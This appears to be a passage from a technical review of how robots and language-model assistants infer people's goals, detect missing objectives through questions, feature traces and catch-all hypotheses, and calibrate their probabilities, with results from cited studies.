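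Carey prefers a small shutdown module that is simple enough to verify, works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong, and gives the system no incentive to remove it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) goes further in separating safety from the task. It proves that, across a broad class of problems, no agent that maximises a single reward function can meet five standard criteria for accepting correction at once. The paper instead ranks separate safety rewards above the task reward, so that no gain on the task can outweigh them. An error about what the person wants from the task would then matter less, provided the safety rewards are right. Belsare and colleagues used a much simpler rule of this kind, limiting the robot's control to 80% whatever it inferred. This limit helped participants reach an object that wasn't on the robot's list.

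## Asking the person and adding the missing objective

A cap on the robot's control lets a person reach an object that isn't on the robot's list of possible goals, but the person will have to steer against the robot again next time. The robot can help with that object only after adding it to the list, and often only the person knows what is missing.

### What a question can reveal

In the running example, the assistant is 99% sure of A after five steps toward C. Suppose it asks "A or B?" and expects the answer to be right 95% of the time. A person who wants C has no useful answer, because "A" raises the assistant's belief in A to 99.95% and "B" lowers it only to 84%.

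The assistant might not even ask. A common rule is to choose the question whose answer should reduce uncertainty the most, measured in bits. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses this rule to choose pairs of robot movements for a person to compare. An assistant that is evenly split between objectives A and B has one bit of uncertainty, so it could learn a lot from a question. Once it is 99% sure of one of them, it has only 0.08 bits left and expects to learn almost nothing from any question about A and B.

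The rule fails in a similar way when objectives are weighted features. Suppose two paths are equally high and equally far from the laptop, but one passes closer to the person's body, for which the robot has no feature. Every set of weights gives the two paths the same value, so the robot predicts each answer with a probability of 50%, and the rule gives the question a score of zero. Yet this comparison could reveal that a feature is missing. If the robot showed the pair eight times and the person always picked the same path, its model would give that result a probability of 1 in 128.

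Allowing the answer "neither" helps if the assistant has a hypothesis that predicts it. Suppose a catch-all hypothesis has a prior of 5% and gives "neither" a probability of 95%, while A and B each give it 2.5%. One such answer raises the probability of the catch-all to 67%. This indicates that an objective is probably missing, but the assistant needs another kind of question to find out what it is.

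| Question | What the person does | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between options | Picks one of two paths | How the known features trade off |
| Demonstrate | Guides the arm through the whole task | A misfit and, indirectly, its cause |
| Name what matters | Says or types it | A missing feature, if the robot can measure it |
| Show a feature | Moves the arm from where the feature is strong to where it is weak | A missing feature, even one that is hard to describe |

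### Showing the robot a missing feature

Zurek and colleagues' robot asked for demonstrations when none of its objectives fitted. A demonstration mixes everything the person cares about, so the robot has to learn both what matters and how much from the same few movements. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) separate the two. When the robot's existing features explain a person's push poorly, it learns a new feature and then corrects its reward.

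When a person pushes the arm, the robot estimates β. If β is above a threshold, the robot learns from the push as usual. Otherwise, it asks for several feature traces. To give one, the person moves the arm from a place where the missing feature is strong to a place where it is weak. For example, to teach distance from a laptop, they start directly above it and move outward until the distance feels comfortable.

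The robot then trains a small neural network φ that gives each state s, such as a position of the arm, a value between 0 and 1. The value should fall along every trace, but people's hands wobble, so the robot treats each pair of states as a noisy comparison:

P(s has more of the feature than s′) = exp(φ(s)) ÷ [exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′))]

Even a short movement provides many comparisons, since a trace with 39 states, the average in the robot experiments, contains 741 pairs. Comparisons within a trace don't show how one trace relates to another, so the training also treats all traces' starting points as equal to each other, and does the same for their end points. Finally, the robot adds φ to its features with a weight of zero, learns from the push that it couldn't explain before, and plans a new path.

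In the first experiments, an expert taught a real seven-jointed robot arm six features, including distance from a laptop and the angle of a cup. With ten traces, most of the learned features closely resembled the true ones across 10,000 test states, many of them far from the traces. The feature that penalised passing between two objects was the least accurate. Training on the positions of the joints and objects together with the orientation of the hand was surprisingly hard, because the network picked up accidental correlations. The researchers therefore used only positions or only orientations for each feature, which in effect built in knowledge of which inputs were relevant.

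They then tested the full reward in three tasks, each with one missing feature. For comparison, they gave a neural network the known features and trained it to learn a reward from whole demonstrations. Feature traces led to a more accurate reward at every amount of data (p < 0.0001) and to better paths (p = 0.0001), although the demonstrations contained more states than the traces.

Twelve people new to the method also taught three features in a simulator. Their features were much better than untrained ones and not significantly worse than the expert's (p = 0.0964). Combined with an expert's corrections, these features still gave a more accurate reward than expert demonstrations did. But all 12 people had a technical background, and the researchers told them which features to teach. The study therefore didn't test whether someone who pushes a robot away can work out which feature it is missing.

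*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) presents an extended version in which the robot starts with no features and learns up to three. With features taught by an expert, the method again beat learning from demonstrations alone. With features taught by the 12 novices, it had no reliable advantage, so errors that do little harm in one feature seem to add up when a reward combines several. The comparison put the novices at a disadvantage because they had worked in a simulator, while the other method got expert data from the real robot.

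### Asking about a feature that people taught badly

Sometimes the robot has the right feature but the demonstrations give little information about it. The robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask* detects such features by their high variance across demonstrations. What counts as high variance differs between features, so Merker and colleagues simulated a demonstrator attending to each possible combination of features and recorded the variances. The robot uses these variances and Bayes' rule to find the set of features that the person most probably neglected. Four features allow 16 possible sets, but 20 would allow over a million, so a language model first removes features that look irrelevant to the task.

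The robot then names the neglected features in a fixed sentence, such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for new demonstrations. When it learns the reward, it relies on the new demonstrations mainly for the features it named and on the old ones for the rest.

In simulation, where a demonstrator gave ten demonstrations and then up to five more, asking about the diagnosed features generally recovered the reward better than asking about random ones. In the study with people, 12 participants guided a real arm carrying a mug. The researchers told them all four objectives: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and keep away from the laptop and from people. Each participant gave new demonstrations after three kinds of request:

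| Request | Change in reward | Workload score | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|
| More demonstrations, without guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 people |
| The same, after watching the robot's current path | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 people |
| The same, after the robot names the feature | 0.021 | 25.6 | 5 people |

The explanation did significantly better than either alternative (p < 0.001), though a gain of 0.021 is only about 2% of the range between the worst and best test paths. The differences in workload and preference were not significant. People who had watched the robot's path often misjudged which feature was the problem.

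The gain depended on both the explanation and the weighting. When the researchers weighted all demonstrations equally, those given after an explanation lowered the reward by 0.017, about as much as the others did. After an explanation, people concentrated on the named feature and became less consistent on the rest, and an unweighted method can wrongly treat that inconsistency as indifference. When the researchers applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. But the weighting is only justified if the robot has told people where to direct their attention.

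The researchers made sure the explanation always named the right feature, so the study doesn't show what happens after a wrong diagnosis. The method also helps only when the feature is already in the hypothesis space and the evidence about it is weak, since a robot cannot calculate the variance of a feature it doesn't have.

*Asking Smarter Questions* starts from the same diagnosis but uses comparisons instead of new demonstrations. The robot keeps what it has learned about the well-taught features, discards what it believes about the neglected ones, and assumes that the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. This makes the robot uncertain about the neglected features again, so its rule for choosing the most informative question now favours pairs of paths that differ in them. The method fixes the problem of an assistant that is too sure to ask, but only if the right feature is already on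 the list, because the robot has no belief to discard about a missing feature.

In two simulated scenes, with one or two neglected features, this raised the reward by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with ordinary question selection. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in one set-up. If the diagnosis wrongly flagged a well-taught feature, the robot threw away correct information and had to relearn it from the person's answers.

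Merker and colleagues then gave 12 people ten comparisons for each of two tasks, again with the correct diagnosis supplied. Resetting the beliefs and naming the neglected feature before the questions each improved the reward (p < 0.001 for both), and doing both improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects. Naming the feature also reduced the workload. Participants rated the physical demand at 3.8, compared with 31.7 among the people who gave demonstrations in the earlier study, but the difference in overall workload between the two studies was not significant.

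Directing people's attention to one feature can lead them to ignore the others. In the simulations with one neglected feature, the reward peaked after a few questions and then declined, because the simulated person answered only about that feature and the robot learned nothing about how to balance it against the others. One participant had the same difficulty and wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature.

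### Adding features from a person's words

A person can also say what is missing. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) starts from a typed correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model checks whether the robot's existing features cover the correction. If they don't, it names a new feature and writes the code to measure it. It may then widen the feature, from the laptop to all electronics, and remove features that no longer matter. Demonstrations then determine each feature's weight. The new feature gets no separate test before the robot uses it, so the person discovers a bad edit by seeing the robot's next path, and then corrects the robot again.

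The paper compares this method with three others in small navigation tasks. One can only add features, another starts with a long list and can only remove them, and the third asks the language model for a complete new list in a single step. A reward of 1 is the best possible and 0 the worst:

| Edits needed | All three edits | Only adding | Only removing | Single request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
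| Widen | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Add and remove | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Add, widen and remove | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

All the methods used GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, so the single request might do better with a current one.

*Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024) introduced the method that can only add features. In that paper's tests, the method recovered single missing features almost perfectly in simple two-dimensional worlds, and did better than asking a language model directly for features, which tended to produce many irrelevant ones. But over a sequence of five corrections with changing objects, its performance fell as it accumulated unnecessary features. The method with all three edits learned the right reward after one or two corrections and kept it.

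Twelve people also typed corrections for simulated robots. The researchers assigned them a preference, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, and showed them the path to aim for. The participants rated the new method higher than the add-only one for task performance (p = 0.035), understanding what they meant (p = 0.006) and avoiding unintended consequences (p = 0.047).

Most people share these preferences. The paper acknowledges that the method fails for personal or counterintuitive ones, because it relies on the language model's common sense. That is a serious limit for an assistant, since its designers have probably thought of the common preferences already. The method also learns from a correction only which features matter, so it ignores the degree in a request such as "even further away".

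### Testing a guess before relying on it

A language model can supply a hypothesis without any evidence that it is true. In *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a household robot checks such guesses as part of its plan. When the robot cannot reach its given goal using only what it knows, a language model proposes facts that would make the goal reachable, such as "there may be a plate in the fridge", and the conditions under which the robot could check them. The planner gives handling an object a penalty ten times as large while a guess about that object remains unchecked, so the robot tends to check first.

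In one test, a real robot was told to bring a zero-sugar drink. It guessed that there was one in the fridge, picked up a can, examined it from four sides and rejected it. The language model then proposed the kitchen island, where the robot found the right can. In another test, a robot guessed that a microwave button added ten seconds, saw the display rise by five and revised its model.

Planners that could not add hypotheses failed consistently in a simulated world of blocks and machines with unknown effects. On long tasks there, the method replanned about 38.5% less often than a language model that planned by itself. Its mistakes on the real robot came mostly from faulty checks, such as mistaking a fish burger for a chicken burger.

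These hypotheses are about the world. The robot takes the person's goal from the instruction, and any concept it lacks must appear there, so it would not discover that the person wanted something else. An assistant could still treat a possible objective as an unconfirmed hypothesis and check it before relying on it. The check would have to use the person's answers or later behaviour, because a camera can confirm that a can is in the fridge but not what someone wants.

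The five methods differ in all three steps:

| Method | What triggers it | Who supplies the hypothesis | How it is tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature traces | A push with low β | The person, by moving the arm | No acceptance test |
| Targeted explanations | High variance in a known feature | Nobody, as it is already listed | New demonstrations |
| Targeted comparisons | The same diagnosis | Nobody, as it is already listed | The person's choices |
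| Representation editing | A typed correction | A language model, from the person's words | The person watches the next path |
| Model expansion | A goal the robot can't reach | A language model | A planned observation |

### Learning too much from one odd input

A robot that adds a feature after every strange push will sometimes mistake an accidental push for a permanent preference. Bobu and colleagues leave open how a robot should decide whether to keep a new feature, but they suggest recalculating β to see whether the enlarged feature set explains the person's input, or showing the person what the robot has learned.

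The first test is weak if the robot reuses the push that prompted the new feature, because the new feature can make β̂ very high whatever the person meant, as with the sideways push earlier. Later pushes would be better evidence.

If the assistant keeps a list of goals, later behaviour can quickly correct the mistake of adding a goal the person doesn't have. Suppose a person who wants A takes three steps toward C to avoid a spill, and the assistant adds C with the same prior as A. C is then 4,096 times as probable as A. When the person turns back, each step toward A has a probability of 0.80 under goal A and about 0.067 under goal C, so A is ahead again after four steps. If C had started with a hundredth of A's prior, two steps would have been enough. But C stays on the list, and a longer list makes it harder to detect later that another objective is missing. An assistant therefore needs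 a way to remove objectives that nobody has pursued for a long time.

### The burden of questions, and wants without names

Each false alarm can also waste the person's time. Suppose a robot gets 20 ordinary pushes a week and its confidence wrongly falls below the threshold for 5% of them. If it asks for ten feature traces each time, the person gives ten useless traces a week. A quick question first, such as "Was that push about something other than height?", would avoid most of those traces. Merker and colleagues propose a similar exchange for known features, in which the robot asks whether a feature matters before it requests demonstrations.

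People also differ in the help they want. Five participants preferred to watch the robot's path first, and one of them found it easier to make a small change to an existing movement than to think about an abstract feature. Two preferred no guidance, and one of them said that knowing what had confused the robot made them think harder about how to correct it.

In these studies, the researchers told participants which features to teach, which objectives to pursue or which path to aim for. None of the studies asked people to teach a preference they had discovered themselves. Someone at home may know only that the robot's movements are unpleasant. Bobu and colleagues give comfort as an example of a feature so abstract that a person might not know how to teach it, and suggest that combining feature traces with other kinds of input may work better.

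People may find it easier to recognise a preference in a list than to name it unprompted. *From Weights to Words* (2026) has a language model give reasons for everyday choices, group them into a small number of named dimensions and score each option on every dimension. A person could pick a dimension from such a list, though a list built from common reasons may leave out an unusual preference. Language-model assistants can also propose new goals in conversation. A person who can't name the problem may still be able to repeatedly choose the same one of two paths that the robot rates as equally good, which at least shows that its features are incomplete.

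## Language-model assistants that write their own hypotheses

An assistant that uses a language model to write its own hypotheses can still miss a person's true goal. The model can describe almost any goal in words, including goals its designers never considered, but the assistant uses Bayes' rule to compare only the goals it has written down. If it writes "wants A" and "wants B" but never "wants C", five steps toward C will make it 99% sure of A, just as with a fixed list.

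The hypotheses an assistant proposes and keeps long enough to act on therefore matter more than those it could express. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) tested this on 30 quiz questions in *Open-Universe Assistance Games*. Their ranking method always found the right answer when it was among 20 candidates, but was right only 33% of the time when a model had to write ten candidates itself. Other ranking methods scored between 27% and 34%, which suggests that the problem was the candidates rather than the ranking. Quiz questions test knowledge, so the drop could be smaller or larger for people's goals.

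### Inferring goals from a conversation

The ranking method belongs to a system called GOOD (Goals from Open-ended Dialogue), which has two versions. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, describe the first, which works in rounds:

1. The assistant asks a question and the user replies.
2. For each goal on the list, a language model plays a person who has that goal. The assistant adds up the log probabilities that the model gives to the words of the real reply.
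3. The model also plays a person without being told any goal. This is the "unspecified goal".
4. If the reply is most probable under the unspecified goal, the assistant asks a language model for new goals. It also removes goals that look irrelevant or have stayed in last place for several rounds.
5. The assistant scores the reply again with the new list and acts on the leading goals. If the unspecified goal is still ahead, it does nothing.

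The unspecified goal is a catch-all hypothesis that predicts roughly what people in general would say. Suppose the list contains "wants cocoa" and "wants noodles", and the user asks for something refreshing. If the model gives this reply a probability of 1 in 50,000 under cocoa, 1 in 200,000 under noodles and 1 in 10,000 under the unspecified goal, these normalise to 16%, 4% and 80%, so the assistant looks for new goals. Without the unspecified goal, it would have been 80% sure of cocoa.

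Like the earlier tests against random choice, this measures fit relative to a reference, not absolute fit. As written, the procedure scores only the latest reply, given the conversation so far, and doesn't multiply that score by the results of earlier rounds. As a result, one vague reply can trigger a search, and weak signs of a missing goal don't add up over several replies.

Ma and colleagues tested whether adding the unspecified goal lowers accuracy when the list is already complete. They used multiple-choice questions, with the correct answer as the "reply" and four rewordings of each of the five options as the list. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 94.4% to 93.2% with a small Llama 3 model and from 88.3% to 86.4% with a larger one. Because the right goal was always on the list, the test doesn't show how often the trigger works when the right goal is missing.

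They also tested the whole system with ten simulated shoppers and five simulated users of a household robot. Human judges rated its results significantly higher than those of a version that simply asked a language model for the most likely goal, but not significantly higher than those of an assistant that kept no list of goals and acted directly on the conversation.

The 2025 version has no unspecified goal. It proposes new goals after every round of conversation, however well the old ones fit. One of its two ranking methods shows a language model pairs of candidates and asks which is more likely. A clear win or loss counts for two points. If the model judges both likely, each gets one point for a win, and if it judges both unlikely, each gets one point for a loss. The estimated win rate is

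win rate = (win points + 1) ÷ (win points + loss points + 2)

In the experiments, the assistant acted on a candidate only if this rate was at least 85% and its variance was low. A candidate with three clear wins and no losses scores 7/8, or 87.5%, which is high enough even if the three candidates it beat were absurd. The verdict "both unlikely" comes closest to measuring absolute fit, because it allows every candidate to fail at once, but it helps only if the model gives it.

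Ma and colleagues tested this version on shopping, household tasks and two kinds of programming, using simulated users and language-model judges. In each area, at least one configuration matched or beat assistants that worked from the full conversation or a summary, though each round was somewhat more expensive. Some of the simulated users had unusual wishes, such as a dinner chosen by tarot reading. The scores mostly measure the quality of the conversations and the finished work, so they don't show how often a user's real goal was missing from the list.

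### Proposing goals from actions

What people do can suggest goals as well. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, studied a game in which someone stacks lettered blocks to spell a word and observers try to guess it. The blocks in each round could spell between 145 and 807 English words. Their program considers only a few of these at a time, and after each move it does the following:

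1. It proposes N words by completing the letters stacked so far, using statistics about which letters tend to follow which.
2. It simulates how a person spelling each word would plan, and uses the Boltzmann model to work out how probable the moves so far would be.
3. It weights each new word by its prior times the probability of the moves, divided by the probability of proposing that word. The division stops words that come to mind easily from getting an unfair advantage.
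4. It updates the weights of its earlier guesses and draws N survivors from old and new together, favouring those with high weights.

If someone has stacked the letters "ink", the program may propose "pink". If the person then puts a T on top of the P, "pink" becomes improbable and the program usually discards it.

The program searches at every move, so it doesn't depend on detecting a misfit. This is useful when a wrong goal happens to explain the behaviour well, as it easily can in a rich hypothesis space.

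In an experiment with 100 people, the program's guesses were most like theirs when it considered only two words (N = 2). The overlap was 0.35, on a scale where 1 means identical guesses, compared with 0.31 for exact inference over every possible word. Two halves of the participants overlapped with each other by only 0.44. In rounds designed to mislead them, both the program and the participants tended to hold on to plausible early guesses, which is a drawback of considering so few words.

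The hypothesis space is still limited to a dictionary, so the program could not identify a surname. The program does calculate the average weight of the new words in step 3, which could reveal this gap because it estimates how probable the moves were under the whole dictionary. Box's check uses this probability, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use the weights only to compare words.

Ghose and colleagues built a kitchen robot that uses a method called BALI (Bidirectional Action-Language Inference) to infer which dish a person wants from their words and actions. A person might ask for something sweet and healthy and then start fetching ingredients. After each action, a language model summarises the session, lists dishes that would fit and scores how well each one matches the evidence. Dishes that lose support are removed, and new ones can be added. The robot then plans a few steps ahead and takes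 the action that best suits the listed dishes and the stated preferences.

No fixed level of misfit triggers a new dish, because the model reconsiders the whole list each time. Questions do have an explicit trigger. The robot asks when

entropy of its belief > interruption penalty × log(number of listed goals)

The penalty is high just after a question and then falls. As with the earlier rule for choosing questions, a robot that is confidently wrong is the least likely to ask, because entropy is low when one dish has nearly all the probability.

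Ghose and colleagues ran 967 simulated sessions in which the robot had no list of the 30 recipes that the simulated person might be making:

| Method | Unneeded steps | Right dish ranked first | Right dish in top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model alone | 13.1 | 56.4% of the time | 87.3% |
| Actions only | 11.8 | 49.8% | 87.3% |
| GOOD | 13.4 | 56.7% | 89.8% |
| BALI without questions | 4.9 | 57.5% | 98.1% |
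| BALI with questions | 4.1 | 75.2% | 98.8% |

When BALI asked no questions, it ranked the right dish first barely more often than GOOD did, so most of the reduction in unneeded steps probably came from its planning. GOOD was also at a disadvantage because it uses only dialogue. Asking roughly two questions per session raised BALI's accuracy by 18 percentage points. However, the recipes were ordinary pastas, stews, salads, oatmeals, smoothies and parfaits, which a language model would readily suggest. The only tests with people were three demonstrations with members of the research group.

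Deciding when to revise a hypothesis is simpler when the hypothesis can visibly fail. *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language* (Ravichandran, Diller and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that can broaden a search from "red backpack" to "backpack" to "bag" if it finds nothing. The robot also revises its guess about what the instruction requires, but it tests these guesses against its surroundings, not the person's behaviour.

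### Goals that people leave unsaid

People often state only part of what they want. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent. The user expects a credit card payment at the end of the month, but the chatbot pays immediately from the checking account and triggers overdraft fees.

The researchers tested how well language models find such hidden goals by generating 500 planning problems in five standard settings. Each simulated person had two to six goals, and the researchers left one to five of them off the list they gave the model. They also gave the person false beliefs about the starting situation, so the person's plan would not work in reality. The model saw the remaining goals, the plan, and both the real starting situation and the one the person believed in, and had to name all the person's goals.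 Every hidden goal was among the facts that the plan was meant to bring about, so the model could express all of them.

In a second experiment, the models first asked questions, and another language model that had the true goals answered them. The table shows how often two of the models found every hidden goal without adding any extra ones:

| Setting | Gemma, no questions | Gemma, with questions | Qwen, no questions | Qwen, with questions |
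|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 18% | 55% | 27% | 35% |
| Serving sandwiches | 24% | 32% | 25% | 22% |
| Deliveries by truck | 32% | 42% | 45% | 45% |
| Planetary rovers | 29% | 39% | 56% | 52% |
| Satellites | 8% | 9% | 15% | 16% |

The wording of the prompt also mattered. On the delivery problems without questions, a slightly different prompt lowered Gemma's score from 32% to 16% and Qwen's from 45% to 33%.

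Asking helped Gemma in every setting but had mixed results for Qwen. This is surprising, because the answering model often just listed the goals. It also made mistakes, such as claiming that the assistant's list was complete when it wasn't. After asking, both models more often added goals that the person didn't have. Gemma did so in 33% of its answers, up from 17%, and Qwen in 36%, up from 11%.

None of the models asked a question unless the prompt told them to. But the first prompts explicitly requested an answer, so this is weak evidence about how the models behave in ordinary conversation. Gemma and Qwen are also fairly small open models, with 26 and 27 billion parameters, and stronger ones might do better.

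### Requests outside a fixed list

Designers of dialogue systems have long had to handle requests that their systems don't support. A typical system assigns each request to one of a fixed set of intents, such as checking a balance or booking a flight. Out-of-scope detection is the task of recognising requests that match none of them. In 2019, Larson and colleagues released CLINC150, a data set with 150 intents in ten domains and 1,200 out-of-scope requests. They found that classifiers that did well on the supported intents struggled to recognise out-of-scope ones.

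One tested approach rejects a request if the probability of the most likely intent falls below a threshold. This has the same weakness as an ordinary posterior, because the probabilities add up to 1 over the listed intents. Another approach trains the classifier on out-of-scope requests as an extra category, which serves as a learned catch-all but depends on having suitable examples.

The evidence is more direct here than in most of the robotics experiments. A single sentence can clearly show that a request is unsupported, whereas a single step toward C could easily be a slip by someone who wants A. But an out-of-scope detector tests one request at a time, so it would miss the problem in the bank example. "Pay my rent" is a supported request, and the detector would be right to accept it. The user's wish to avoid an overdraft might become apparent only later, for instance if they keep cancelling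 payments, so the assistant would have to monitor their behaviour over time.

### When the listed goals seem not to fit

Sometimes a language model has to judge a list of goals that someone else wrote. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, gave four models such lists together with some or all of the actions in a plan. They counted an answer as correct if the true goal was among those the model ranked joint first:

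| Method | 10% of actions shown | All actions shown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 45% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3% | 25% |
| Counting completed necessary steps | 45% | 99% |

GPT-OSS got its high early score partly by naming about five goals at once, compared with 1.3 for the step-counting method. GPT-4o barely improved as it saw more actions, so its answers seem to have depended more on its prior expectations than on what the person did.

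The prompt stated that one of the listed goals was correct and required the scores to add up to 1, so the models had no proper way to report that none of the goals fitted. The true goal was always listed, but the prompt didn't mention that some actions might be missing, and the gaps made some sequences look impossible. The models' explanations therefore give some evidence of how they handle an apparent misfit.

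GPT-OSS ignored the gap in one case and gave every goal the same score in another. Qwen once declared the sequence impossible and refused to answer. In another problem it chose a goal that wasn't on the list, but its reasoning was confused, so this doesn't look like successful detection. Equal scores are particularly unhelpful to an assistant because they could mean that every goal fits or that none does, whereas a refusal at least shows that there is a problem.

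### Are the models' probabilities good enough?

A model can rank goals correctly as long as it gives the better one a higher score. Most checks for a missing objective also need calibrated probabilities, so that if a reply has a probability of 1% under some goal, about 1% of people with that goal would give it. GOOD's multiple-choice tests measured ranking, so its high accuracy on them is little evidence of calibration.

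Small errors add up quickly over a conversation. Suppose a person who wants noodles only hints at it, but the language model, when playing someone who wants noodles, asks for them outright. The model might then give each word of the person's real reply a probability 10% lower under the noodles goal than under the unspecified goal. After 20 words, the unspecified goal would be about eight times as probable as the noodles goal, even though the person wants noodles. An anytime-valid test with a threshold of 100 would raise a false alarm at the 44th word.

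Log loss also depends on phrasing, because a long or unusual reply is improbable under every goal. This effect cancels out when the assistant compares goals, but not when it compares the loss with a fixed threshold. A predictive check could correct for it. The model would play a person with the leading goal and generate several hundred replies to the same question, and the check would test whether the real reply is less probable than nearly all of them. Neither version of GOOD does this. Real people might still fail such a check too often, because language models tend to assign higher probability to their own writing than to human writing. GOOD's experiments could not reveal this problem because their users were language models.

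GOOD's first version also needs the probability of every word in the user's reply, which Ma and colleagues could get only from open models such as Llama. Pairwise comparisons work with closed models too, but they produce win rates, which can't replace likelihoods in a log loss or a ratio test.

Asking a model directly for its probabilities has other problems. Gusmão and colleagues found that GPT-4o's scores often contradicted its own explanations, and that all four models were overconfident when they had seen few actions. The models also tended to neglect goals in the middle of the list.

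Another option is to use the language model only to write the hypotheses. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model turns a scene description into possible goals and rules, and a planner then calculates how probable the person's actions are under each goal. When the language model made the inferences itself from the same goals and rules, its answers matched people's judgements significantly less well. This result favours calculating the likelihoods separately, although human judgements aren't always right. Separate calculation is feasible in the study's mazes and food-truck scenes because a planner can work out good routes there. For open conversation, there is no comparable way to calculate what a person with a given goal would say, so the likelihoods still have to come from a language model.
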